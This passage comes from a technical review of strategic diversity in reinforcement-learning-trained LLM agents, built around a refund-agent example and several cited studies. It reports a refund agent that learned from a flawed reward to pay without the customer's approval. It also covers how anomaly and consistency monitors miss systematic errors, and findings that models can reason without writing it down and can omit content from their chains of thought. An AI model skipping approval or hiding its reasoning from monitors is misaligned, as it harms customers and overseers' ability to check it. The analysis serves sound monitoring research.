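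They also found that agents with the same underlying model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents with the same surrounding software. An operator who switches to a new model should therefore expect to need a new profile, even if nothing else in the system changes.

A complete fingerprint is possible when the agent has very few choices. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for games in which each player either cooperates or acts selfishly. The same model then translated each strategy into a short program. In a game with four players, a program sees only how many of the other three cooperated in each earlier round, so there are four possibilities per round. Over seven rounds, the number of histories it might face is

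$$4^0 + 4^1 + \dots + 4^6 = 5{,}461$$

The researchers ran every program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated. A developer can read such a program, test it on every history that could arise in a game of that length, and reject it before anyone uses it.

This is the strongest case for uniform behaviour, but it depends as much on the game being small as on the strategy being fixed. If a customer could reply to a refund agent in 20 meaningfully different ways at each turn, the same sum over seven turns would give about 67 million histories. The players in these games are also ordinary programs, whereas a refund agent generates each step afresh.

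### When the failure is the normal behaviour

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines *anomaly detection* as looking for runs that depart from normal or expected behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025), an anomaly detection system, labels a run normal or abnormal based on the tools the agent called, their inputs and outputs, and their order. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which an operator may be unable to see.

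Monitoring that flags rare behaviour is more precise when an agent behaves uniformly. Suppose a shop's monitor flags any sequence of tool calls that made up less than 1% of past runs, and the agent skips the customer's confirmation in 20 of the month's 10,000 refunds. Reviewers must read 120 runs to find those 20 if a uniform agent also takes harmless but unusual routes in 100 runs, and 1,020 if a more varied agent does so in 1,000.

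Now suppose the mistake is part of the agent's routine, and the agent refunds 100 gift-card orders to credit cards. In each case it looks up the order, asks for confirmation and issues the refund, as it does in the other 9,900 runs. The monitor flags none of the 100, and the error looks more normal the more reliably the agent repeats it. Recording where the money goes wouldn't help either, because a credit card is an ordinary place to send a refund.

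The solution is to compare each run with a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own past. A rule that checks the refund against the original payment method would catch all 100 errors. A detector can also learn from examples that people know to be correct. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a detector on correct runs and on versions of them altered to contain errors. The detector did better than general-purpose language models, which had trouble telling the altered runs from the correct ones. It may still miss errors unlike those in its training data.

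A systematic failure in coding agents can look ordinary. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 repairs that none of the 19 agents completed, although each needed only a short change to one file and human annotators had rated them as quick. The best agents opened the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. They did not understand how the parts of the program fit together, and a list of their actions would not show this.

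In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that an operator misses because nobody installed the right check. The gift-card error is the second kind, since the order record shows how the customer paid. But if an agent misunderstands which tablet the customer means, and the customer says yes to a vague question, the log may show nothing wrong.

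A loss of variety can itself go unnoticed. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed this drop, though this is a single case and concerns outputs rather than strategies.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

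A mistake that happens every time is much easier to investigate than an occasional one. If an agent fails on a particular order in every run, a developer can reproduce the fault, change something, and learn from one more run whether the change worked. If it fails on that order in 10% of runs, the developer needs ten attempts on average to see the fault again. One clean run after the change is weak evidence that it worked, because the run had a 90% chance of being clean anyway. It takes 29 clean runs with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen below 10%.

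Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats in this way. They split it into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around that average. They call the variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. For a task with one pass-or-fail test and a success rate of $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, the failure rate, so

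$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

An agent's error-incoherence is 0 on a task it never completes successfully, because its errors are purely systematic. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the value is 0.9, and its errors are mostly erratic.

The study covered science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and software repairs, usually with at least 30 samples per question or task. Errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks need more steps, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each software repair into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had more erratic errors, although the two halves scored about equally well.

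Removing an agent's other strategies would not necessarily let developers reproduce its failures, which weakens one argument for uniform agents. An agent with a single strategy may still fail unpredictably, because small differences accumulate over a long run. Larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. All the commercial models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

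Combining several attempts is a simple remedy for erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that agents acting in the world can rarely use this remedy.

They also believe that the targets in their tests closely matched what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve. The reward for Bao and colleagues' refund agent had this fault. It never checked for a clear yes, so the agent learned to go ahead without one. The finding that errors are often erratic therefore offers little reassurance about habits that an agent learns from a faulty reward.

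### When every run agrees

Repeated runs can also reveal errors. If three runs of a search agent give three different answers, at least two are wrong, and an operator can send the question to a person. This check cannot catch the errors of an agent that always gives the same answer.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to testing how much this matters. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and read documents. For three of the four, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

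The table shows how varied each model's actions were and how well disagreement between runs revealed its failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure triggers a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column, calculated from Mehta's figures, is the share of a model's errors that an operator would miss by trusting every answer that three runs agree on.

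| Model | Different action sequences in 10 runs | AUROC | Errors missed when three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.62 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 0.78 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 0.71 | 26% |

The alarm worked worst for Claude, the most consistent model. In 61% of the cases where most of Claude's runs gave a wrong answer, the runs had used no more than two different action sequences in total, compared with 25% for Llama. Claude was also the most accurate of the four models, so an operator could still have good reason to prefer it.

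Gemini's varied behaviour made it easier to check only by some methods. Comparing answers across runs hardly helped, because the runs often agreed on a wrong answer. Counting its action sequences worked much better. Questions on which it used more than four different sequences included 54% of its failures, and 72% of those questions were failures. For an agent like this, a monitor that checks only final answers misses the more useful evidence.

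Comparing four models can't answer this question, because they differ in much more than consistency. Hard questions also produce more errors and more varied behaviour. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which had few inconsistent runs to analyse. Nobody has repeated the test on one model before and after RL.

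Running an agent three times triples the cost. Outside a search task, the extra runs could also repeat an action, such as issuing the same refund three times. To prevent this, an operator would have to stop each run before it changed the database, or give the extra runs a copy of the database.

The errors that this alarm misses are easier to see in question answering without tools. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same as that answer. In models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

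They then tested *semantic entropy*, which measures how many different meanings appear among the samples. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This drop is almost true by definition, since a measure of disagreement can't flag samples selected for agreeing. The more informative result is that other detectors also got worse, including small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

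Adding a second model's internal activity to the classifier raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors about science from 0.79 to 0.87. The two models need to make different mistakes for this to work, and here they mostly did. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This low overlap is more encouraging than the multiple-choice results on errors shared between a model and its judge, perhaps because free-form answers can be wrong in more ways.

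If RL makes an agent repeat the same errors instead of making varied ones, comparing runs will reveal fewer of them. But an agent can lose strategic variety without repeating its errors. For example, an agent that always searches before answering can still search for different things in each run and reach different answers.

### Uniform actions and readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this *chain of thought* as well as the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. It is especially useful for systematic errors, such as an agent repeatedly sending gift-card refunds to credit cards. Each refund looks normal, but if the agent first writes that the policy allows refunds to any card on the account, a monitor can catch the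 mistake the first time.

Uniform actions do not guarantee informative reasoning, because an agent can follow the same routine whether it explains every step or none. Written reasoning can also vary without being informative, as in template collapse, where the text hardly depends on the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Monitors commonly include a second language model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes from tests of unreleased models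 that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

One of these changes is that models need to write down less. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they still cannot easily sustain this over very long texts.

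*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining also reasoned better without writing, and some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. RL and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

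RL could therefore make an agent's actions more uniform while also making its reasoning a less reliable guide to them. Neither AISI nor OpenAI measured strategic variety, so their results do not show whether agents that lose more of it also become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

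## Training for variety, or settling on one approved strategy

A developer can train an agent to keep several strategies, or choose one and make the agent follow it. Keeping several helps when a fault stops only some of them, but it takes more testing and sometimes lowers the success rate. Choosing one makes the agent easier to check but leaves it with no alternative when that strategy stops working. A developer can also combine the two policies by training for variety and prescribing only the few steps where a mistake would be serious.

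### Rewarding a run for being different

The main test on agents comes from Fu and colleagues, whose method, TJPO (trajectory-guided joint policy optimisation), adds a reward for variety to group-based RL. An obvious way to do this is to measure the diversity $D$ of a group of runs and add it to every run's reward. That achieves nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average:

$$(r_i + \lambda D) - \operatorname{mean}(r_1 + \lambda D, \dots, r_G + \lambda D) = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

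The bonus raises each reward and the average by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage stays the same.

TJPO therefore gives each run its own credit, the average distance between its trajectory descriptor and those of the other runs in the group:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert, \qquad \tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

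In the earlier spray-bottle example, seven runs follow one route and the eighth follows another, 0.47 away. The eighth run gets a credit of 0.47, and the others get 0.47/7, or 0.067, each. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the adjustment is +0.79 for the eighth run and −0.11 for each of the others. All eight runs succeeded, so comparing their rewards would have produced no training signal, but the credit pushes the agent towards the rarer route.

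The formula also gives credit to failed runs. If only one run in eight succeeds, each failure has an advantage of −0.38, and a credit of +0.79 would make an unusual failure more likely. This may be one reason some versions of TJPO lower the success rate more than others.

Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the simulated household chores. Their baseline was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation. They ran each trained agent eight times on 128 tasks, with these results for the pairwise credit at $\lambda = 0.3$:

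| Training | Success | Location diversity | Action-type diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| TJPO, credit for different locations | 90.5% | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| TJPO, credit for different action types | 86.8% | 0.100 | 0.078 |

With credit for varied locations, location diversity rose by about half and the agent failed 11 more of its 1,024 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. Credit for varied action types lowered the success rate by nearly five points. The pattern reversed with the determinant score, which puts more weight on duplicates. The action-type version matched GiGPO's 91.6% success rate, while the location version fell to 87.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, which is too little evidence to conclude that one descriptor reduces success less than the other.

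Raising $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the credit, from 0.1 to 0.3 increased location diversity from 0.094 to 0.132. Raising it to 0.5 increased diversity only slightly more, to 0.136, with 90.0% success. Successful runs at $\lambda = 0.5$ took 8.1 steps on average, compared with 9.2 for GiGPO, so the agent's greater variety did not come from wandering around.

On the spray-bottle task, TJPO's eight successful runs took three routes, with three runs on one, four on another and one on the last, which raises PCMD from 0.25 to 0.68. The three shortest runs skipped a stop that GiGPO's agent always made. The routes differed only in how the agent searched for the bottle, and once it had the bottle, it took the same steps to the cabinet every time. A shop would want a similar pattern from a refund agent, with several ways of finding the right order and one way of paying the money back.

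### When part of the environment closes

To test whether the variety was useful, Fu and colleagues picked 15 chores that an agent can complete with an object from either of two kinds of place. They closed off each kind in turn, which gave 30 cases, and ran both agents eight times on each, using TJPO with $\lambda = 0.5$. In one condition, the user told the agent which places to avoid, and a run counted as a success only if the agent finished the chore without going there. In the other, the agent found out that the places were unavailable when it first tried one.

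| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original chores | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids some places | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Some places are unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The gains are 8.3 and 7.5 points. The 7.5-point gain would be about twice its standard error if all the runs were independent. But each agent was trained only once, and its 240 runs cover only 15 chores, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also chose chores that had a working alternative, which favours the agent with more strategies.

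The varied agent's gain must have come from what the agents did after meeting a closure, not from some of its runs happening to avoid the closed place. Each kind of place was closed equally often, so an agent that goes first to one kind in a share $p$ of its runs meets a closure with probability $p$ in half the cases and $1-p$ in the other half, an average of 50% whatever $p$ is. If runs that never met a closure succeeded as often as on the original chores, GiGPO's agent recovered from about 57% of closures and TJPO's from about 73%.

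A shop could use that benefit, because an agent that can switch strategy during a run doesn't need to spread its runs evenly across strategies beforehand. GiGPO's agent recovered more than half the time, which suggests that a narrow agent is better able to recover than the word "collapse" implies.

When some places were forbidden, training for variety made the agent better at following the instruction that ruled them out. A shop that wants a fixed rule may therefore benefit from starting with an agent that has several strategies.

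### Rehearsing every strategy the agent has found

TJPO can only credit a strategy that appears in the current group of runs. Replay methods store successful examples and keep training on them, so a strategy can survive even after the model stops producing it. Neither of the two methods described here has been tested with agents; one comes from ModeBench's short-answer tasks and the other from writing database queries.

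In Re:Max, d'Aliberti and colleagues give each training problem its own store. Each update goes as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one and labels its strategy.
2. If a correct attempt uses a strategy that is not yet in the store, the program saves that attempt. It keeps one example per strategy and at most 16 per problem.
3. The method picks the next problem that has anything stored, in a fixed rotation.
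4. The model trains on all of that problem's examples with equal weight, alongside the ordinary RL update from the new attempts.

For a store $\mathcal{B}$, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where $e_c$ is the saved example of strategy $c$ and $|e_c|$ its length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops long examples from dominating.

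In the simple model of the feedback loop, ordinary RL pushes a strategy's score up by $p_i(1-P)$, which vanishes as the strategy becomes rare. With $k$ stored strategies, rehearsal adds a push of

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{k} - p_i\right)$$

which grows to $\lambda/k$ as $p_i$ falls towards zero. It turns negative once a strategy has more than its equal share.

Re:Max adds this loss to MaxRL, an RL method that gives successes more weight when they are scarce. Across the five ModeBench tasks, the average changes compared with MaxRL alone were:

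| Model | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +31 points | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +13 points | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15 points | +0.09 |

These gains in accuracy were so large partly because ordinary RL often had little to learn from. When the smallest model trained on Python problems with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, only 1.5% of its groups contained both successes and failures. Rehearsal gave it a training signal anyway. In another test with the same variant, storing just one correct example per problem raised the share of problems solved from 44% to 71%, and storing every strategy raised it to 80%. PCMD rose from 0.004 to 0.22 with one example and to 0.37 with every strategy, so more than half of the added variety came from storing a single correct example per problem.

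Results were more mixed when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model once on each of four tasks. In graph colouring, Re:Max raised the share of problems solved from 40% to 82% and PCMD from 0.06 to 0.35. In meal planning, where the untrained model was already good, the trained model solved 78% of problems instead of 76%, and PCMD fell slightly.

A KL penalty sometimes preserves variety too. With a strong penalty, the smallest model in meal planning kept a PCMD of 0.93 and solved 83% of problems, compared with 0.56 and 80% when rehearsal was added to Dr. GRPO. The penalty worked there because it kept the model close to the base model, which was already varied. On linear equations, the same penalty cut the share solved to 21%, while rehearsal, which preserves strategies the model discovers during training, reached 82%.

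Rehearsal takes little computing, adding 1.1% to total running time in one comparison. Labelling each success reliably during training is harder. Stored trajectories can also go out of date. If the shop changes its refund policy, the developer must delete examples that followed the old policy, or the agent will keep practising a forbidden strategy.

### Searching for strategies before training starts

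A rare strategy may never appear in training, which leaves nothing to store. EliteReplay, from Moussa and colleagues, therefore searches for strategies before training. A second language model lists 24 general approaches to writing database queries. For each of 1,000 questions, the untrained model first writes eight queries freely. It then writes 64 more, each time told to use a particular approach, preferably one that has not yet worked for that question. A program runs every query and keeps one correct example for each combination of approach and structure.

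The search raised the number of filled combinations from 1,132 to 2,708. During RL, the model also trains on a fixed set of 1,500 of these examples, weighted at 5%, with GRPO weighted at 95%.

On BIRD, the benchmark it was trained on, the resulting model kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while four other RL methods kept 34% to 39%. On Spider, a benchmark with unfamiliar databases, it kept 60%, while the others kept 30% to 37%. Its single-attempt accuracy was the highest on Spider, at 78.6%, but on BIRD it was 52.5%, at the low end of the trained models' range of 52% to 56%. Increasing the rehearsal weight to 15% lowered the BIRD accuracy to 50.3%.

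The rehearsal has to continue throughout RL. When Moussa and colleagues trained the model on the same examples first and then ran GRPO without them, accuracy rose to 56.9%, but the model produced only 3.0 distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts, the same as with GRPO alone. With continued rehearsal, it produced 9.1. Rehearsing ordinary correct samples instead of the searched examples gave 7.4, so most of the benefit came from rehearsal and a smaller part from the search.

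Another test used questions with two valid readings. Asked for the average earnings of all poker players, for example, a model can calculate the average from individual earnings or look up a stored figure. In 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both readings for 27% of questions, GRPO for 4% and the base model for 37%. Covering both readings is useful to someone who can look through many queries. A customer gets only one run of a refund agent, so an agent that picks each reading half the time would send back the wrong tablet for half the customers. It should ask each customer which tablet they mean.

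### Bonuses for unlikely runs and rare answers

Two simpler methods change the reward and need no store or strategy labels. Both have results mainly from mathematics.

*Differential smoothing*, from Gai and colleagues, adjusts each run's advantage according to how probable the run was:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i - \gamma_p \log \pi(y_i) & \text{if the run is correct} \\ A_i + \gamma_n \log \pi(y_i) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

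The method raises advantage most for unlikely correct runs and lowers it most for unlikely wrong runs. With $\gamma_p = 0.03$, the setting used for an arithmetic game, a correct run 1,000 times less likely than another receives an advantage 0.21 higher. Across several models and mathematics tests, the method improved single-attempt accuracy over GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

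Those gains are in pass@k, which doesn't measure how many strategies an agent uses. The formula also rewards correct runs that are improbable for any reason, including odd wording, so an agent could earn the bonus by phrasing the same question more strangely.

Treating correct and wrong runs differently seems to matter. Gai and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus, which encourages variety in correct and wrong runs alike, improved results within eight attempts by 3.4% on a task with an average of 15.7 solutions per problem, but worsened them by 9.0% on a task with an average of 1.5. A refund has only a few acceptable strategies and many ways to go wrong, so an ordinary entropy bonus would probably worsen results there too.

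*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* rewards rare final answers. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$\min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve its results on new ones, perhaps because the model kept revisiting answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus helped. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty after an answer has appeared four times. Another version penalises repeated answers within the current batch, to keep the trained model's attempts varied. Both versions outperformed GRPO in nearly all comparisons, which covered two models and between one and 32 attempts per problem.

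This bonus would reward a refund agent for rare outcomes, which are usually mistakes because every acceptable strategy returns the same amount to the same card. The developer would have to count strategies instead of outcomes, which would require labels after all.

### Choosing one strategy on purpose

The alternative is to pick one strategy, test it and require the agent to use it. For refunds, the natural choice is for the agent to state the item, amount and destination, then wait for a clear yes before paying. None of the studies above tests such a policy, so the case for it rests on argument rather than test results.

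With one approved strategy, customers and employees would know what to expect, and employees could take over a conversation halfway through without working out what the agent had already agreed to. Auditing would be simpler because a program could search the log for any refund without a yes before it, and every hit would be a violation. Testers would have one strategy to cover instead of several.

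Other software agents could rely on it too. Suppose a warehouse agent acts on what the refund agent does, and each must choose between two equally good conventions, such as paying before or after the parcel arrives. If both choose independently with the same frequencies, the chance that they match is $1 - \text{PCMD}$, which is 50% for an even split, 82% for 90:10, and 100% when both always choose the same convention. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with more agents. Three agents with four strategies each have 64 possible combinations.

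*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) describes one way to train a shared convention. The method fine-tunes language models to play classic two-player games, with a reward of 1 for the action that an agreed solution calls for and −1 for any other. This supports settling on one strategy only indirectly, since the paper does not compare uniform and varied agents in service work. One of the games, Matching Pennies, also shows a limit of the argument. One player wins by matching the other's choice and the other by avoiding a match, so a predictable player loses. A fraudster who learns a refund agent's fixed routine has a similar advantage.

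A developer can impose the approved strategy through training, instructions or software. In the earlier GRPO example, a run that paid the right card without asking could earn the same reward as the runs that asked. If the scoring procedure instead gives 0 to any refund the customer hasn't approved, that run's advantage in the group of four becomes −1.73, the same as for paying the wrong card. Training must also include conversations in which the customer's answer goes missing. Otherwise the agent may learn to make the refund anyway, as Bao and colleagues' refund agent did.

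Instructions are quicker to change, but the agent may not follow them every time. Software gives the strongest guarantee, because the refund tool can block any payment that lacks recorded approval or goes to a card the policy doesn't allow.

Choosing a strategy in this way and letting RL narrow the agent's range of strategies can both make every run alike, but RL may leave the agent with a strategy that nobody chose or tested.

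### When the approved strategy stops working

An always-confirm agent can't issue any refunds on a day when customers' replies don't get through. This may be acceptable for an irreversible step, since a late refund is easier to fix than one sent to the wrong card. But the shop then needs someone to handle the delayed refunds.

A less obvious danger is that the approved strategy was flawed from the start. If the confirmation message leaves out which card will receive the money, every customer sees the same incomplete question. Customers who must confirm everything may also stop reading the messages. An operator would need a second strategy in use to notice these problems by comparing error rates.

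An approved strategy is easier to replace if the developer imposed it through an instruction or software rule than through training. A change to the instruction or rule takes effect at once, and the model still has its other strategies. If training has reduced the probability of those strategies to near zero, the developer would need stored examples or new demonstrations to bring them back. This is a good reason to keep variety in the model and put the restriction outside it. The result with forbidden places, though small, also supports this approach.

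### Changing behaviour without retraining

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more variety, but the results vary by model. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off and raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts rose from 0.67 to 1.15, while the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 62% to 56%. With Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, mostly because the model kept generating until it hit the length limit. For small models that RL had already narrowed, no temperature between 0.5 and 2.0 raised PCMD above 0.021 on any task where they could measure it, compared with up to 0.56 for models trained with rehearsal.

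Penalizing repeated words doesn't make an agent visit different places either. Fu and colleagues applied two such penalties to the GiGPO agent, and location diversity moved from 0.086 to at most 0.090.

Explicit strategy instructions look more promising, though they can only bring out strategies that the model can still carry out. In Moussa and colleagues' archive, which used a base model before RL, two correct queries for the same question used different strategies 66% of the time when the search had asked for particular approaches, compared with 46% for the same number of ordinary attempts. On ModeBench's linear equations, removing a hint about the order of steps gave two frontier models more varied solutions, but small RL-trained models still had a PCMD of zero.

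A second model may supply strategies that the first has lost, although the two can share mistakes and the operator must test both.

### Where the refund agent needs variety

A refund involves several decisions, and they don't all call for the same policy:

| Decision | Suggested policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which tablet the customer means | Keep two strategies: ask, or use the records | Either can fail while the other works |
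| Where the money may go | One rule, enforced by software | The order record settles it |
| Whether to pay | One fixed confirmation, then wait for a yes | The payment may be irreversible |
| Whether to send progress updates | Leave it open, with little testing | It rarely affects the outcome |

Most of the value of variety comes from the case in the first row. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and its order records are out of date for 2% of them. An agent that can only use the records passes 200 cases to staff. If it can switch to asking, and that works nine times out of ten, staff get only 20. At five minutes a case, the second strategy saves them 15 hours a month. Testing it with 300 extra runs, at three minutes of review each, also takes 15 hours, which the shop recovers in a month. If the records were out of date for only 0.05% of refunds, recovering that time would take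 40 months, and the shop should hand those cases to a person instead.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices when the records are out of date. If it doesn't, it will never switch strategies, and the shop would have paid to test a strategy that the agent doesn't use when it's needed. Testers should therefore include orders with out-of-date records and check that the agent switches.

A developer who used TJPO here would have to choose the descriptor carefully. If runs earned credit for asking for approval at different times, training would reward a run for issuing the refund before asking. The developer should give credit only for differences in how the agent identified the tablet, and only to runs that got approval before issuing the refund.
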